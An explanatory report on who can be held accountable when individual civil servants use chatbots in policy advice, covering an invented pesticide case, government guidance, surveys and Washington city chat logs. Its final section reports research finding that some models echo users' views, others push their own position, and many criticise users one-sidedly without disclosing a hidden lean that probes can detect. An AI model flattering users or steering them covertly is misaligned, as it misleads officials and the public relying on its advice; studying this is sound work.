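# Accountability for AI's influence on policy when individual staff decide how AI is used

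## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

Civil servants in many countries now use chatbots and similar tools to summarise research, draft briefing papers and suggest options to ministers. In many public bodies, each official decides alone whether to use AI, which tool to use, how to word the question, how carefully to check the answer and whether to disclose the use. AI can therefore influence what a government does without any institution having decided that it should, and often without leaving records that would let anyone trace that influence later. Accountability for the influence concerns who can explain it afterwards, to whom, and from what evidence. The tools are mostly generative AI, which produces new text, images or code on request. Software that decides individual cases, such as benefit claims, raises different problems.

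### An invented briefing note

In this invented example, a ministry is considering a tighter rule on pesticides. Farmers may now spray as close as five metres to a river, and the proposal would raise that to ten. An analyst who has two days to review twelve studies uploads them to the ministry's own chatbot and asks for a summary of the evidence, including the cost to farmers. (What a user types or uploads is a prompt, and a prompt together with the system's answer is an exchange.) The answer opens with the costs and relies mainly on four of the studies. The analyst checks those four against the originals, finds that the summary reports them accurately, corrects one figure and sends a two-page note to a manager.

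The manager sees a tidy note with four sound citations. The note does not include the prompt, so the manager cannot tell that the analyst asked about costs and the chatbot put them first. It also does not mention the eight other studies.

The manager wants the note cut to half a page and pastes it into a free public chatbot, which the ministry's guidance allows for text that is not confidential. The chatbot's shorter version omits the sentence saying that all the cost estimates come from a single region. The political adviser who receives it cannot tell that a caveat is missing or that two different tools have handled the text. On a train, the adviser uses an app that the ministry has never approved to ask a third chatbot for three options to put to the minister. It offers the present rule, a voluntary code, and ten metres with an exemption for small farms. These look sensible and go into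 the submission, and the minister picks the exemption and signs. Ten metres with no exemption never came up, but the minister cannot tell whether officials weighed and rejected that option or never considered it.

Nobody here lied, and every figure in the submission is correct. Suppose that two years later the river is no cleaner, because most of the farms along it turn out to be small, and a parliamentary committee asks why the ministry never considered the plain ten-metre rule. The minister relied on the adviser, who relied on the half-page and on a conversation since deleted. The manager remembers wanting something shorter, and the analyst did check the sources. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* raises this concern about real governments, where people pass answers up the chain of authority without asking why one consideration outranked another.

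### Accountability and the problem of many hands

The committee is asking for accountability, a word that people attach to almost anything good in government. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compares the popular concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defines accountability more narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An actor can be one official or a whole agency. A forum can be a superior, a minister, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The consequences range from fines and dismissal to embarrassment in front of the cameras, and the forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints against public bodies) can expose a failure and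 leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

Bovens insists that transparency alone does not amount to accountability. A ministry can publish a list of its chatbots without anyone having to answer a question about a particular briefing note. Accountability also concerns past conduct, so it depends on what evidence survives. In the invented case, most of the elements of accountability are present. The minister must appear, the committee can ask questions, and the minister's career may suffer, but the minister cannot supply the explanation. The same gap exists lower down because, in Bovens's account of a ministerial system, each link in the chain is a forum for the people below and an actor towards the people above. The manager is the analyst's forum, but did not know there was anything to ask about.

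Some of this difficulty is much older than chatbots. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Dennis Thompson (1980) called it the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame everyone together, and Thompson thought both distort what responsibility means. He proposed judging each person by a causal test and a volitional one. Under these tests, as Thompson (2014) explains in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, people are responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance.

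Chatbots give everyone in the chain a new way to plead ignorance. Thompson offers two ways to limit such excuses. One is to describe the outcome more narrowly. "The river is still polluted" has many causes, but "the plain ten-metre rule never reached the minister" has only three or four, and the adviser is plainly one of them. The other is to ask what a competent official should have expected. Thompson argues that an executive can be responsible for a drilling crew's mistake without having foreseen that specific mistake, because some kinds of fault are common enough that anyone in charge should guard against them. Omissions in summaries are surely a fault of this kind. So "I did not know what it had dropped" is a weak excuse for the analyst, who knew that a chatbot had written the draft, and a much better one for the minister, who did not. An official who doesn't disclose using AI withholds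 the warning that would have made the next reader careful.

Even sharing blame fairly may not be enough, because the harm an organisation does can exceed the sum of its members' faults. Thompson therefore wants governments to name particular people in advance to oversee how an organisation works, so that someone is answerable for its structure. Thompson still insists on finding out who did what, and criticises the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for reporting failures to share information without identifying who had failed to share it. Without those names, anyone redesigning jobs in response would not have known which ones to change.

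### Discretion at the counter and at the desk

In the invented ministry, nobody decided how AI should be used in the note, because the choice fell within each person's discretion, the freedom that a rule or an employer leaves an official to choose how to do the work. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980), the classic study of discretion, covers teachers, police officers, social workers and legal-aid lawyers. They have too many cases, too little money and vague goals, so they interpret policy case by case and fall back on routines. Together, these routines can change a policy in ways its makers never intended.

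That last point also applies to chatbots, since thousands of small private choices about prompts could add up in the same way. But policy work differs from social work. A social worker makes a decision about a person, who learns of it and can usually complain. A policy official writes a text that other officials will rewrite. If the text matters, it becomes a rule for everybody, and no one outside government receives a decision signed by a named official.

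Policy officials may also have more discretion than outsiders imagine. Edward Page's *How Policy is Really Made* (2006) draws on interviews with about 120 British officials who had worked on secondary legislation and about 150 in middle-ranking policy jobs. One team had to redesign the grant to local councils, and its ministers had apparently said little more than that the new system should be "fairer" and "more easily understandable". Senior people seldom supervised the work closely. Officials had been in their posts for an average of 17 months when Page interviewed them. One, who had never done policy work, was assigned to write regulations for a major agency and managed by finding the departmental solicitor and asking a colleague's uncle, who was a member of parliament. Page and Jenkins (2005) call this "improvised expertise" in *Policy bureaucracy*. It can matter a great deal because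 so much of a policy lies in its details. In Page's example, the way a law defines a dangerous dog determines whether the law is powerful or hardly applies to anything.

These interviews took place in Britain twenty years ago. In Sweden, Page found that a politically appointed state secretary met even fairly junior staff every week, and officials did not have to guess what their superiors wanted. Still, a chatbot would especially appeal to an official who is new to a subject, short of time and working from a vague instruction.

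Hidden influences on government decisions are nothing new, as AlgorithmWatch concedes. Nobody logged the conversation with the uncle, and Page describes a dispute over whether a minister had ever approved the Scottish Parliament building project, in which no record of the approval could be found and the minister had died. But the uncle advised one team, while a single chatbot can advise thousands of officials in a week. If it tends to leave things out, the omissions will appear in many notes at once. Chatbots also have an advantage over the uncle, because software can keep an exact copy of every exchange.

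### How a chatbot answers, and who can see it

A language model, the software behind a chatbot, has learned from a large body of text which words tend to follow which. It writes an answer one fragment at a time, choosing each from the likely continuations of everything that came before. Most chatbots choose partly at random, so the same question asked twice can get different answers. The answer can also change if one word of the question changes, if there are earlier messages in the conversation, or if the model is updated.

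The model may also receive more than the user's words. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes QChat, an assistant that the Australian state's government built for its employees. The central department that runs QChat adds instructions on safety and tone, and each agency can add its own. Two officials in different agencies could therefore type the same sentence and, without knowing it, send the model different prompts.

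Whether anyone can recover an exchange later depends first on where it took place. There are three situations, and the invented note passed through all three.

The analyst used a tool that the employer had approved and could log. A log is a record the software makes automatically of who used it, when, and with what input and output. This is the best case for accountability, but the log helps only if someone reads it. Queensland's transport department had 3,020 active QChat users, who held 72,000 conversations between February 2024 and June 2025. It also had a dashboard that showed their activity and summarised the types of conversation. The Queensland Audit Office found that the department was not using the dashboard to monitor how staff used QChat or to spot new risks, and relied mainly on the tool's built-in safeguards. Those safeguards help the tool refuse requests for things like weapons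 or misinformation. A polite summary that put the costs first would not have triggered them. The department agreed to set up monitoring, but a dashboard of conversation types would not have revealed the problem with that summary either. To find it, someone would have had to open the exchange and compare it with the twelve studies.

The manager's use of a public chatbot is an example of a second situation, in which the employer permits the use but cannot see it. According to Apolitical, an organisation that supports governments with training, British guidance encourages civil servants to keep sensitive data out of generative AI, treat its answers as possibly misleading and verify them. Such advice may improve how staff use AI, but it doesn't let the employer see that use. If the exchange is stored in an account with an outside company, an official who follows the guidance leaves the employer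 no more evidence than one who ignores it. Boston's city government surveyed its staff and learned a fair amount about how many used such tools and for what, but a survey cannot show which sentences in a particular memo came from a chatbot.

The adviser's use of an app on the train is shadow use, which means using AI for work on one's own initiative, without the employer's approval or an institutional rule. People who do this have a reason to keep quiet, so asking them later for the exchange may amount to asking them to confess. Staff can also easily switch between approved and shadow use in the middle of a task. Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues (2026), in *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations*, interviewed 31 public servants and experts across eight European administrations and found that staff moved between official and outside tools depending on convenience and the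 task. A complete log of the official tool may therefore record only part of a piece of work.

### What the committee would need to know

To hold someone to account for AI's part in the pesticide rule, the committee would need to establish:

- at which steps officials used AI, and which tool and version they used;
- the full prompt, including uploaded documents and any instructions that the employer or the vendor had added;
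- the answer as it first appeared, before anyone edited it;
- what the official then kept, changed, checked or threw away, and why;
- what each later reader knew about all this, or should have asked;
- whether the advice would have been different without the AI.

A good log could supply the second and third items and much of the first. The fourth is partly recorded in drafts and partly known only to the official. Thompson's test of ignorance depends on the fifth. AlgorithmWatch complains that official guidance calls for visibility without saying whether it means prompts, outputs, changes or reasoning. This complaint is fair because each would help answer a different question.

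The last item is the hardest to establish, and no record settles it. The committee could run the analyst's prompt again, but the vendor may have withdrawn the model by then, and one new answer would prove little when answers vary between runs. Fifty runs would be more informative. If the costs came first in forty-eight of them, that would suggest the tool or the wording of the prompt was responsible, whereas if they came first in twenty, chance would have played a larger part. Even then, the committee would not know what the analyst would have written without the tool.

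Without a record of an official's exchange with a chatbot, outsiders can only guess from the result whether AI shaped a policy. After the Trump administration announced its tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out a formula that would produce the published numbers, and noticed that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch presents this as a possible case of AI shaping policy but admits that nobody can prove it. An official may have copied the formula from a chatbot, or may have come up with the same crude arithmetic without one.

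## What staff decide for themselves, and how much they use AI

An official who could use a chatbot for policy work has to decide five things: whether to use one, which tool and account to use, what to put in the prompt, how far to check the answer, and whether to tell anyone. In the pesticide example, the analyst, the manager and the adviser each made all five decisions alone. Real governments give their staff guidance on these choices, but most of it is meant to protect confidential information, and much less of it covers the choices that determined which options reached the minister in the example.

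### The guidance and whether it still applies

The Scottish Government released its staff intranet guidance, *Guidance on the use of ChatGPT or AI large language models* (2025), in April 2025 after a freedom of information request, and confirmed that it had issued nothing else to staff on the subject. Its reply to a later request, *Use of large language models and ChatGPT in the public sector* (2026), still referred to its earlier guidance for tools such as ChatGPT. *New Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance available for Scottish public sector* (Fairless, 2026) announced further guidance for all Scottish public bodies on 31 August 2026 but did not mention the intranet text, so Scottish Government civil servants may now have both.

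The Australian Government's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly*, which was on its website in January 2026, covers employees, contractors and consultants, but an agency's own rules take precedence. The Department of Finance, for example, has its own guidance, dated March and April 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance*, the department's guidance covers Microsoft's Copilot as well as public tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and staff must take a course before using any of them.

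The UK Government's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* (2023) is the oldest of these texts, dating from June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT appeared. The government has listed only two changes since, the later in January 2024, and they added a link and an organisation's name. Departments may no longer rely on the guidance from day to day.

### Whether to use AI, and which tool

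All three governments lean towards AI use. The Scottish intranet text, quoted in *Scottish civil servants told not to discuss policy with ChatGPT* (Villegas, 2025), encourages "colleagues to experiment and try different AI tools". The UK Government wants civil servants to be "inquisitive about new technologies", but reminds them that "users are responsible for their own actions". The British and Australian texts give examples of proper and improper use, but officials still decide for themselves on each task.

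The Australian Government does set one firm limit: generative AI "must not make final decisions on government advice, services or outputs". The pesticide case would comply with this rule because the minister made the final decision, even though a chatbot had drawn up the list of options.

Scotland's newer guidance is more cautious about AI. Holyrood's *National guidance cautions Scottish public sector on AI use* (2026) quotes the line that "choosing not to use AI can be the right decision". The Scottish Government's *Using large language models (LLMs)*, a manual for people who write for the public, is stricter and bars them from using a chatbot for "legally complex or policy-critical content". This rule covers only text for the public. If it also applied to advice for ministers, it would have stopped everyone in the pesticide example, assuming they saw their own work as policy-critical.

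In January 2026, the Scottish Government described Microsoft Copilot Chat, which all its staff can use, as its "preferred" tool for general purposes. That wording leaves staff free to use other tools. Australia has built its own chatbot for public servants, which the OECD's *GovAI Chat* (2026) describes as secure and government-controlled. Subject to their agency's policy, Australian staff may also use public chatbots for information marked OFFICIAL, the level for routine government business.

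Some officials may not know which kind of tool they have opened. The Australian Government warns that public tools and those made for organisations can look alike. Microsoft Copilot, for example, is a public website, while Microsoft 365 Copilot is a product for organisations. The government also notes that companies now build generative AI into search engines and office software, where users can't always tell that it is running. An official can therefore use AI, and send text to an outside company, without consciously deciding to do either.

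Staff also choose whether to log in to a chatbot, which most people wouldn't think of as a decision but which can affect whether their chats are saved. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) reports that Kim Lund, the mayor of Bellingham in Washington State, had used both ChatGPT and Claude in the job. When reporters asked the city for its chatbot logs, none of Lund's chats were among them. Lund said the chatbot had not saved them because she had not logged in. She called the work "transitory" and said she now makes sure she is logged in.

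### Why staff leave the approved tool

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published the interview study by Mikalef and colleagues that found staff moving between official and outside tools. The researchers interviewed people between March and November 2025 in the eight administrations, which included the cities of Copenhagen and Helsinki, Germany's development ministry, Italy's social security institute and the Commission's own digital department. They chose people with experience of generative AI, so the interviews can't show how common a habit is among ordinary staff, but they are better evidence of motives.

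Staff use outside tools mainly because they do more. A policy officer told the researchers that there was "a lot more functionality" in commercial tools than in what the workplace provided, although another interviewee called the internal tool "basically a ChatGPT clone". Much of the gap comes from caution. An administration has to check a tool before releasing it, and several interviewees did not know what the EU's data protection law (GDPR) allowed. One senior manager recalled that "nobody knew how GDPR applied to generative models". Administrations responded by limiting access, switching off functions or allowing only public and non-sensitive data. These safeguards made the official tool less convenient, so some staff went to tools their employer had no control over.

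Some administrations had no official tool, so personal accounts were the only option. Rules on commercial tools were often missing or unclear. Employers cannot see this grey-area use, so they can do little more than guess at its extent. One data scientist said "we suspect" that it "is very significant".

Many interviewees had devised their own safeguards and used AI mainly for low-risk tasks. But an official who judges risk by data protection will worry about personal files and feel relaxed about a briefing with no names in it, even though that briefing can still change a minister's mind. Interviewees said AI helped most with briefs, notes and emails, and some used it to generate alternatives and structure their thinking.

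### What goes into the prompt

Governments are strictest about what staff put in prompts, and nearly all their rules on prompts concern secrecy. According to Villegas, Scottish civil servants must keep embargoed press releases, campaign material and the text of ministerial announcements out of AI tools. They must also avoid "terms which could infer future government policy or thinking". For example, the guidance forbids asking what might happen if the Scottish Government set the driving age to 12.

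The guidance justifies this by claiming that generative AI "works like a giant database", so the question could turn up in other people's searches and link the government to the idea. This is mostly wrong, because a language model does not look up one user's question to answer another's. A better reason for caution is that an outside company may store the question and perhaps train a later model on it.

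Taken literally, the rule would keep most policy work out of public chatbots, because policy questions usually begin with "what might happen if". An official could avoid the rule by leaving out Scotland and asking what happens when "a country" lowers its driving age. The answer might then draw on places with very different roads and laws. Anyone who later found the exchange would also have trouble connecting it to a Scottish policy.

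Australian staff may enter more, since routine information is allowed. They must leave out personal information, other people's copyright material and anything marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above, and should assume that whatever they type could become public. Many research papers are under copyright, so staff can't enter them into a public chatbot. If they still ask it to summarise the research, the summary will be based on whatever the model learned in training or can find on the web. The pesticide analyst avoided this problem by using the ministry's own tool.

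There is much less guidance on how to word a question fairly. The Scottish Government's manual for writers recommends that a prompt specify the audience, tone and length, and gives a sample about applying for a disabled parking badge. It says that some tools have "behind-the-scenes settings" that affect the answer, but that writers "do not need to worry about these". That advice is reasonable for someone simplifying a web page, but it would be poor for someone summarising evidence for a minister, because settings can differ between agencies, as they can in Queensland's QChat. Neither this manual nor the Australian guidance warns that a question about costs will tend to produce an answer about costs.

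### How far to check, and whether to tell anyone

Every government covered here requires staff to do some checking of AI output. Scottish civil servants "must also fact check any information supplied by an AI system". Australian staff must check for "fairness, accuracy and bias". Under the Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI*, part of the 2026 guidance, staff should make sure outputs are "accurate enough for your purpose", and the official using the AI is usually the one who knows that purpose.

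These rules create a duty but don't specify how much work it requires. They also deal mostly with what is written. The pesticide analyst would have passed any fact check, but learning what the eight omitted studies contained would have required reading them, which the analyst had used the chatbot to avoid.

In Everett, another city in Washington State, a staff member asked ChatGPT for the main themes in public comments on the city's draft development plan. It put 29 comments in a "high growth" group and reported "significant concerns among respondents about the rapid pace of development". The staff member, who had looked at the comments, replied that their tone supported more housing and higher density, and ChatGPT offered to revise its analysis. Someone who had used ChatGPT instead of looking at the comments would have had no reason to object, and the city might have heard that its residents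 wanted the opposite of what they had written.

Governments give staff the most freedom over whether to tell others that they used AI. Australian staff must "be able to explain, justify and take ownership" of their advice, so they have to answer questions about it, but they do not have to mention AI unprompted. The Scottish manual goes further by asking writers to keep their prompts and outputs and to be transparent about using AI, but again this applies to text for the public.

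New Zealand's guidance is the exception because it deals directly with advice inside government. Digital.govt.nz, the government's website for digital guidance, gives the example of an official who wants to use AI to help with a report for a manager on a decision that will affect a community. Before starting, the official checks the agency's policy, records the use in a public register and notes the data used.

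In Scotland, by contrast, the government would usually have had to rely on the official's word. When asked for ministers' conversations with chatbots, the Scottish Government (2025) replied that it logged attempts to reach AI websites but not the questions or answers.

### How many officials use AI

In early 2024, before most of these tools had officially reached government offices, 30% of the public managers in a Joint Research Centre survey were using generative AI and another 44% planned to (Tangi, Combetto and colleagues, 2024, *The potential of generative AI for the public sector*). The figures probably come from the same survey as *What factors influence perceived artificial intelligence adoption by public managers?* (Grimmelikhuijsen and Tangi, 2024), which covered 576 managers in Germany, Spain, France, the Netherlands, Austria, Poland and Sweden. The paper does not claim that its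 sample is representative. Just over half of its managers worked in organisations that had put at least one AI project into use, mostly in services and internal operations rather than policy decisions.

A more recent conference abstract, *GenAI in the shadows* (Boucher, Tangi and colleagues), also draws on a survey of managers in seven EU countries, perhaps the same one. It contains no new percentages, but it reports that much of the managers' own AI use was shadow use and that the researchers planned to collect more data in 2026.

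The best-documented recent figure is much higher. In the *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), by the research company Public First, 74% of public servants said they used AI, and most of them had started within the past year. The survey covered 3,335 people in Brazil, the United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, South Africa, Saudi Arabia, India, Japan and Singapore.

Use has surely grown, but comparing the 30% and 74% figures, from surveys less than two years apart, can't establish by how much. The Joint Research Centre asked managers about ChatGPT and similar tools, while Public First asked staff at every level about AI, which can cover much more. If the earlier sample was the one drawn from seven EU countries, only France and Germany appear in both surveys, and Public First ranks both among its cautious adopters.

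Public First's *Methodology* explains that the survey's respondents came from online panels, whose members opt in to surveys for a small payment, and answered between 15 November and 5 December 2025. Panel members are probably more at ease with new software than the average council worker. With about 300 respondents per country, even a random sample would have a margin of error of almost six percentage points, so small differences between countries mean little. More than half the respondents worked in local or regional government, and only 36% in national government, where most of the advice to ministers comes from.

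Google sponsored the index, which Public First produced for a think tank, the Center for Data Innovation. The published advice to governments includes working with trusted technology providers and moving to cloud services, and Google is a technology provider that sells cloud services. The 74% could still be correct, and Public First is open about the sponsorship, but Google's commercial interest is a reason to want a similar figure from a source without one.

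Two other surveys of government staff are larger but do not measure the same thing. Apolitical (2026) drew on 5,000 public servants in 26 countries who completed its AI Readiness Check during 2025. The check is a free online tool on a training site, so it attracts people already interested in AI. The consulting firm Accenture and the World Government Summit Organisation surveyed 4,100 frontline staff in 14 countries. Africanews' *AI spending rising, citizen satisfaction lagging, report says* (2026) reports that 73% of them felt empowered, down from 87% three years earlier. That figure does not show how many of them use chatbots.

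A different survey question can also produce a very low figure for AI use. Mikalef and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the software company SAS in which only 13% of public organisations used generative AI every day. An organisation's managers may know of no daily use even though many of its staff consult a chatbot each week.

### Why real use may be higher than admitted use

Some staff have a reason to hide their AI use. Public First, a polling company, found that among enthusiastic AI users whose employers gave them poor access to approved tools, 64% used personal logins and 70% had used AI for work without their manager knowing. These figures don't describe public servants in general. Fewer people would probably have admitted this if their own employer had asked.

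Staff may be embarrassed to admit how much they use AI, even where it is allowed. A data scientist told Mikalef and colleagues, "I have become very dependent on it, more so than I'd like to admit."

Others may answer honestly but leave out a good deal, because they may not think of accepting a rewritten sentence in a word processor, or reading the summary above a list of search results, as using AI. City officials in Washington State made similar distinctions. Everett's communications manager, Simone Tarver, told Sanford that "AI-generated" usually means text the tool wrote from scratch, while "AI-assisted" covers work on existing documents. Bellingham's communications director, Melissa Morin, saw no need to disclose using AI to make technical language more readable. Under that approach, the manager in the pesticide example would have had nothing to report, because the chatbot had only shortened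 a note.

Senior people can also pass on AI text without knowing it. A minister who has never used a chatbot would truthfully say so in a survey, even if staff had used one to start drafting half the papers the minister receives.

Looking at the documents themselves is one way to avoid these problems. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, searched for traces of AI writing in ten series of public documents from American and Chinese government sources. The signal was close to zero in all ten in 2021 and statistically significant in four by 2026. This evidence does not depend on anyone's honesty, but it is limited to the style of published texts. If an official asked a chatbot for three options and wrote them up in their own words, the text would probably show no trace.

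### What officials typed

Chat logs give a more direct view. *GovChat* catalogues chatbots at 53 US federal agencies, all 50 states and 77 local governments. It also collects 3,216 chat threads, or whole conversations, from 2023 to 2026, obtained through public records requests. They come from 15 state and local jurisdictions in Texas, California, Washington, Georgia and Minnesota.

Policy analysis, in which a chatbot can affect what a government does, accounts for 651 of the threads (20.2%). Another 508 (15.8%) concern contracting and 319 (about 10%) concern public outreach. Others involve ordinary office work such as drafting emails. The 20.2% is a share of conversations, so it doesn't measure what share of officials ask such questions or how many policies changed as a result. The 15 jurisdictions can't represent the whole country, and a records request will usually miss chats that nobody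 saved.

The researchers also found that 19% of the legal citations the chatbots generated were erroneous. If such errors were independent, a memo with five of these citations would have about a 65% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.81⁵ ≈ 0.65). The threads go back to 2023, and newer models may do better. The 19% figure also counts errors before any official had a chance to correct them.

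The same study found that officials left "value-laden judgment" to chatbots. Nobody can check such a judgment by looking it up, as they could a citation. Whether a cleaner river is worth a farmer's lost income depends on how much one cares about each, and voters can remove a minister who weighs them badly. A chatbot asked for a recommendation will often weigh them anyway, and its answer may read like a factual finding.

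Sanford's investigation shows what such conversations look like. Two public broadcasters, KNKX and Cascade PBS, asked nearly a dozen Washington cities for two years of ChatGPT logs. They could do this because AI chats about public business are public records in the state, as Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) had advised. They received thousands of pages. Most of the reporting concerns Bellingham and Everett, which replied fastest and most fully. Some of the chats end with the user asking ChatGPT how to export its history, probably because the city had just told staff about the request. So it seems that how complete the logs were depended partly on the staff whose chats were requested.

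Most of the exchanges are about routine tasks such as debugging code, formatting spreadsheets and softening the tone of emails. Some histories start in 2023 with simple questions, such as whether ChatGPT could make slides or summarise a report, and the requests became more frequent and complex over time. By 2025 staff had asked it about increasing the housing supply, gunshot detection tools and the goals of a disaster recovery plan. One person in Everett uploaded a draft ordinance on protecting tenants and asked, "What are policy questions the city should consider?" An official who asks this lets the chatbot suggest which questions the city considers, and any it omits may never come up.

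Mayor Lund sent a letter supporting the Lummi Nation, a Native American tribe near Bellingham, in its application for a state grant to hire a coordinator for crime victims, which the tribe did not get. Her assistant had given ChatGPT the state's call for proposals and asked it to write the letter, including "some facts about violence in native communities". About half the sentences in the final version matched the chatbot's output in whole or in part. Lund says she reads such drafts from top to bottom and changes a word or two, and she considers the result her own words. The logs contain no sign that a chatbot decided whom the city should support, but it supplied much of the argument.

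In spring 2025 Everett's mayor, Cassie Franklin, sent a member of Congress a letter urging support for a bill that would make it easier for cities to buy police drones. ChatGPT had written the entire letter from a three-sentence prompt. The city's IT department had told staff in July 2024 to label AI material released to outsiders "for the purpose of public policy decision making". The letter had no label, and neither did any other document that reporters reviewed. Franklin could not remember whether staff had told her that AI wrote the letter, and said she was "quite comfortable" with them using AI.

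The largest piece of policy work in the logs is Everett's comprehensive plan, which guides the city's development until 2044. A staffer used ChatGPT to analyse racial disparities in housing and told it that accuracy came first. The chatbot repeatedly gave wrong percentages for how many residents in each racial group struggled with housing costs. The staffer noticed and complained, and the published plan appears to contain no factual errors. The city council approved updates that included large paragraphs of the chatbot's text and analysis.

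Franklin was not worried about this, because the document "goes through so many people". With more readers, someone is more likely to catch a wrong number, but each reader may also assume that another has already checked it.

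## How a chatbot's answers change advice, in one document and across many

Many readers may catch a wrong percentage in a document like Everett's plan, but they are less likely to notice a missing option or a cost that always comes first. AlgorithmWatch's *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, a set of guidelines for politicians and officials, lists several parts of advice that a chatbot's answer can affect: the goal, whose interests come first, the explanation of causes and effects, the options and trade-offs, and the justification for the recommendation. In the pesticide example, one chatbot put the farmers' costs ahead of the river and another left out the plain ten-metre rule.

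Some of these changes are accidents of a single answer, and may offset one another across notes. Others recur because the model has a tilt, meaning that its answers systematically lean towards one side of a contested question, and this pushes every note the same way.

### Whose opinion the user gets

*Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) measured tilt with 220 questions that have no correct answer. Fifty were about public policy, such as whether governments should cancel student debt or replace means-tested welfare with a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). The rest covered moral dilemmas, etiquette, software engineering and how far to trust AI. It tested three models that users reach through the companies that make them (GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5) and three that anyone can download (Ministral 14B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer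 30B).

For each question the researchers wrote two opposing one-sentence answers. They then put the question to each model in four ways, always in a new conversation:

- In the forced choice, the model had to pick one of the two answers. The researchers repeated this six times and treated the usual pick as the model's own position.
- In advocacy, the user asked for the strongest good-faith argument for one answer.
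- In the hypothetical, the user had been asked the question by someone else, leaned towards one answer and wanted help thinking it through.
- In advice, the user wanted the same help but faced the decision personally.

A model's "position" here means only what it picks when it has to pick. It need not be anything like a belief.

Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4 according to which answer it supported and how strongly. The researchers set the signs so that a positive score always meant support for the model's own position. Call the score *p* when the user leans towards that position, and *q* when the user leans against it. The two measures are then:

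own influence = (*p* + *q*) / 2

ask influence = (*p* − *q*) / 2

Own influence is how far the replies favour the model's position regardless of who is asking, and ask influence is how far they shift with the user's position. If the replies always agreed completely with the user, *p* would be 4 and *q* would be −4, giving an own influence of 0 and an ask influence of 4. If they always fully supported the model's position, *p* and *q* would both be 4, giving an own influence of 4 and an ask influence of 0. If they never favoured either side, both measures would be 0.

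In advocacy, all six models could argue either side at nearly full strength, with an average ask influence of 3.87. They differed much more when the user asked for help. These are the results for the hypothetical on the 50 policy questions:

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
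| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT amplified the user's view. Sonnet and Muse usually gave no verdict. Pradhan and colleagues describe Grok as overriding the user, and on student debt every one of its replies opened with "No", whichever way the user leaned. But Grok's averages are milder than "overriding" suggests. Adding and subtracting the two measures gives average scores of about 2.9 for replies to users who shared Grok's position and about 0.1, which is close to neutral, for replies to users who opposed it. Since Grok hardly ever withheld a verdict, it probably overruled dissenting users on some questions and agreed with them on others.

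Sonnet and Muse look almost identical in the table, but in the forced choice Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4%. Muse never stated a view as its own in its 282 scored policy replies. An official using either model would see the same careful balance and could not tell which one leaned strongly.

Across all five subjects, 85% of the hypothetical replies that one-sidedly criticised the user's view did not disclose that the model had a position. Sonnet disclosed a view in 42% of its critical replies, Grok in 1% and Muse in none. One-sided criticism appeared in 46% of replies when the user opposed the model's position but in only 16% when the user shared it, so it was not just routine testing of every argument.

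The 85% figure is not for policy questions, on which the models pushed their own positions least. It also counts a flat "No" from Grok as undisclosed because the reply doesn't present the verdict as an opinion, although the disagreement is obvious. Replies that seem even-handed are more worrying than open disagreement. Asked whether a small team should keep its code in one repository or several, Sonnet offered to "pressure-test" the user's view whichever way the user leaned, but both replies favoured a single repository, Sonnet's own preference.

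The researchers could also examine the internal activity that produces a reply in the three downloadable models. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from this activity which side the model would pick if forced. Ministral's policy replies followed the user closely, yet the probe identified Ministral's own side 88% of the time, against 53% for a baseline guess. The researchers then pushed the activity in the opposite direction, which reversed the hypothetical replies of Ministral and Qwen but not those of Muse. So a model can have a lean that doesn't show in its replies, and whoever controls the model could make more of it show without the official who uses it being told.

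These results come from one English wording per framing, with no follow-up questions and with the models' step-by-step reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Models did the scoring, and the researchers had no human scores to check them against. Every user in the hypothetical and advice framings stated a view, but the pesticide analyst stated none.

### The choice of tool

Even so, these results suggest that an employee's choice of chatbot can affect policy advice. Suppose an official leans towards cancelling student debt and asks for help with a briefing. GPT-5.6 Terra would probably strengthen the case for cancelling, Grok 4.6 would argue against it, and Claude Sonnet 5 would set out the case and test it without reaching a verdict. The official may have picked one of them because it was already open. That choice would help determine the briefing's position, though nobody in the ministry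 had decided what the position should be.

Models also differ when they answer real users' questions. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, took 1,019 political conversations that users had held with older versions of ChatGPT and put the users' questions to five newer models. Three other models classified the answers as liberal, conservative or neutral, and all three gave valid judgements on 883 of the conversations. The share of liberal answers exceeded the share of conservative ones by 6 percentage points for the original ChatGPT answers, 7 for Grok 4.1 Fast, 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 24 for Mistral Large 3. The ranking is rough, because most answers from every model were neutral and the three judges agreed only moderately.

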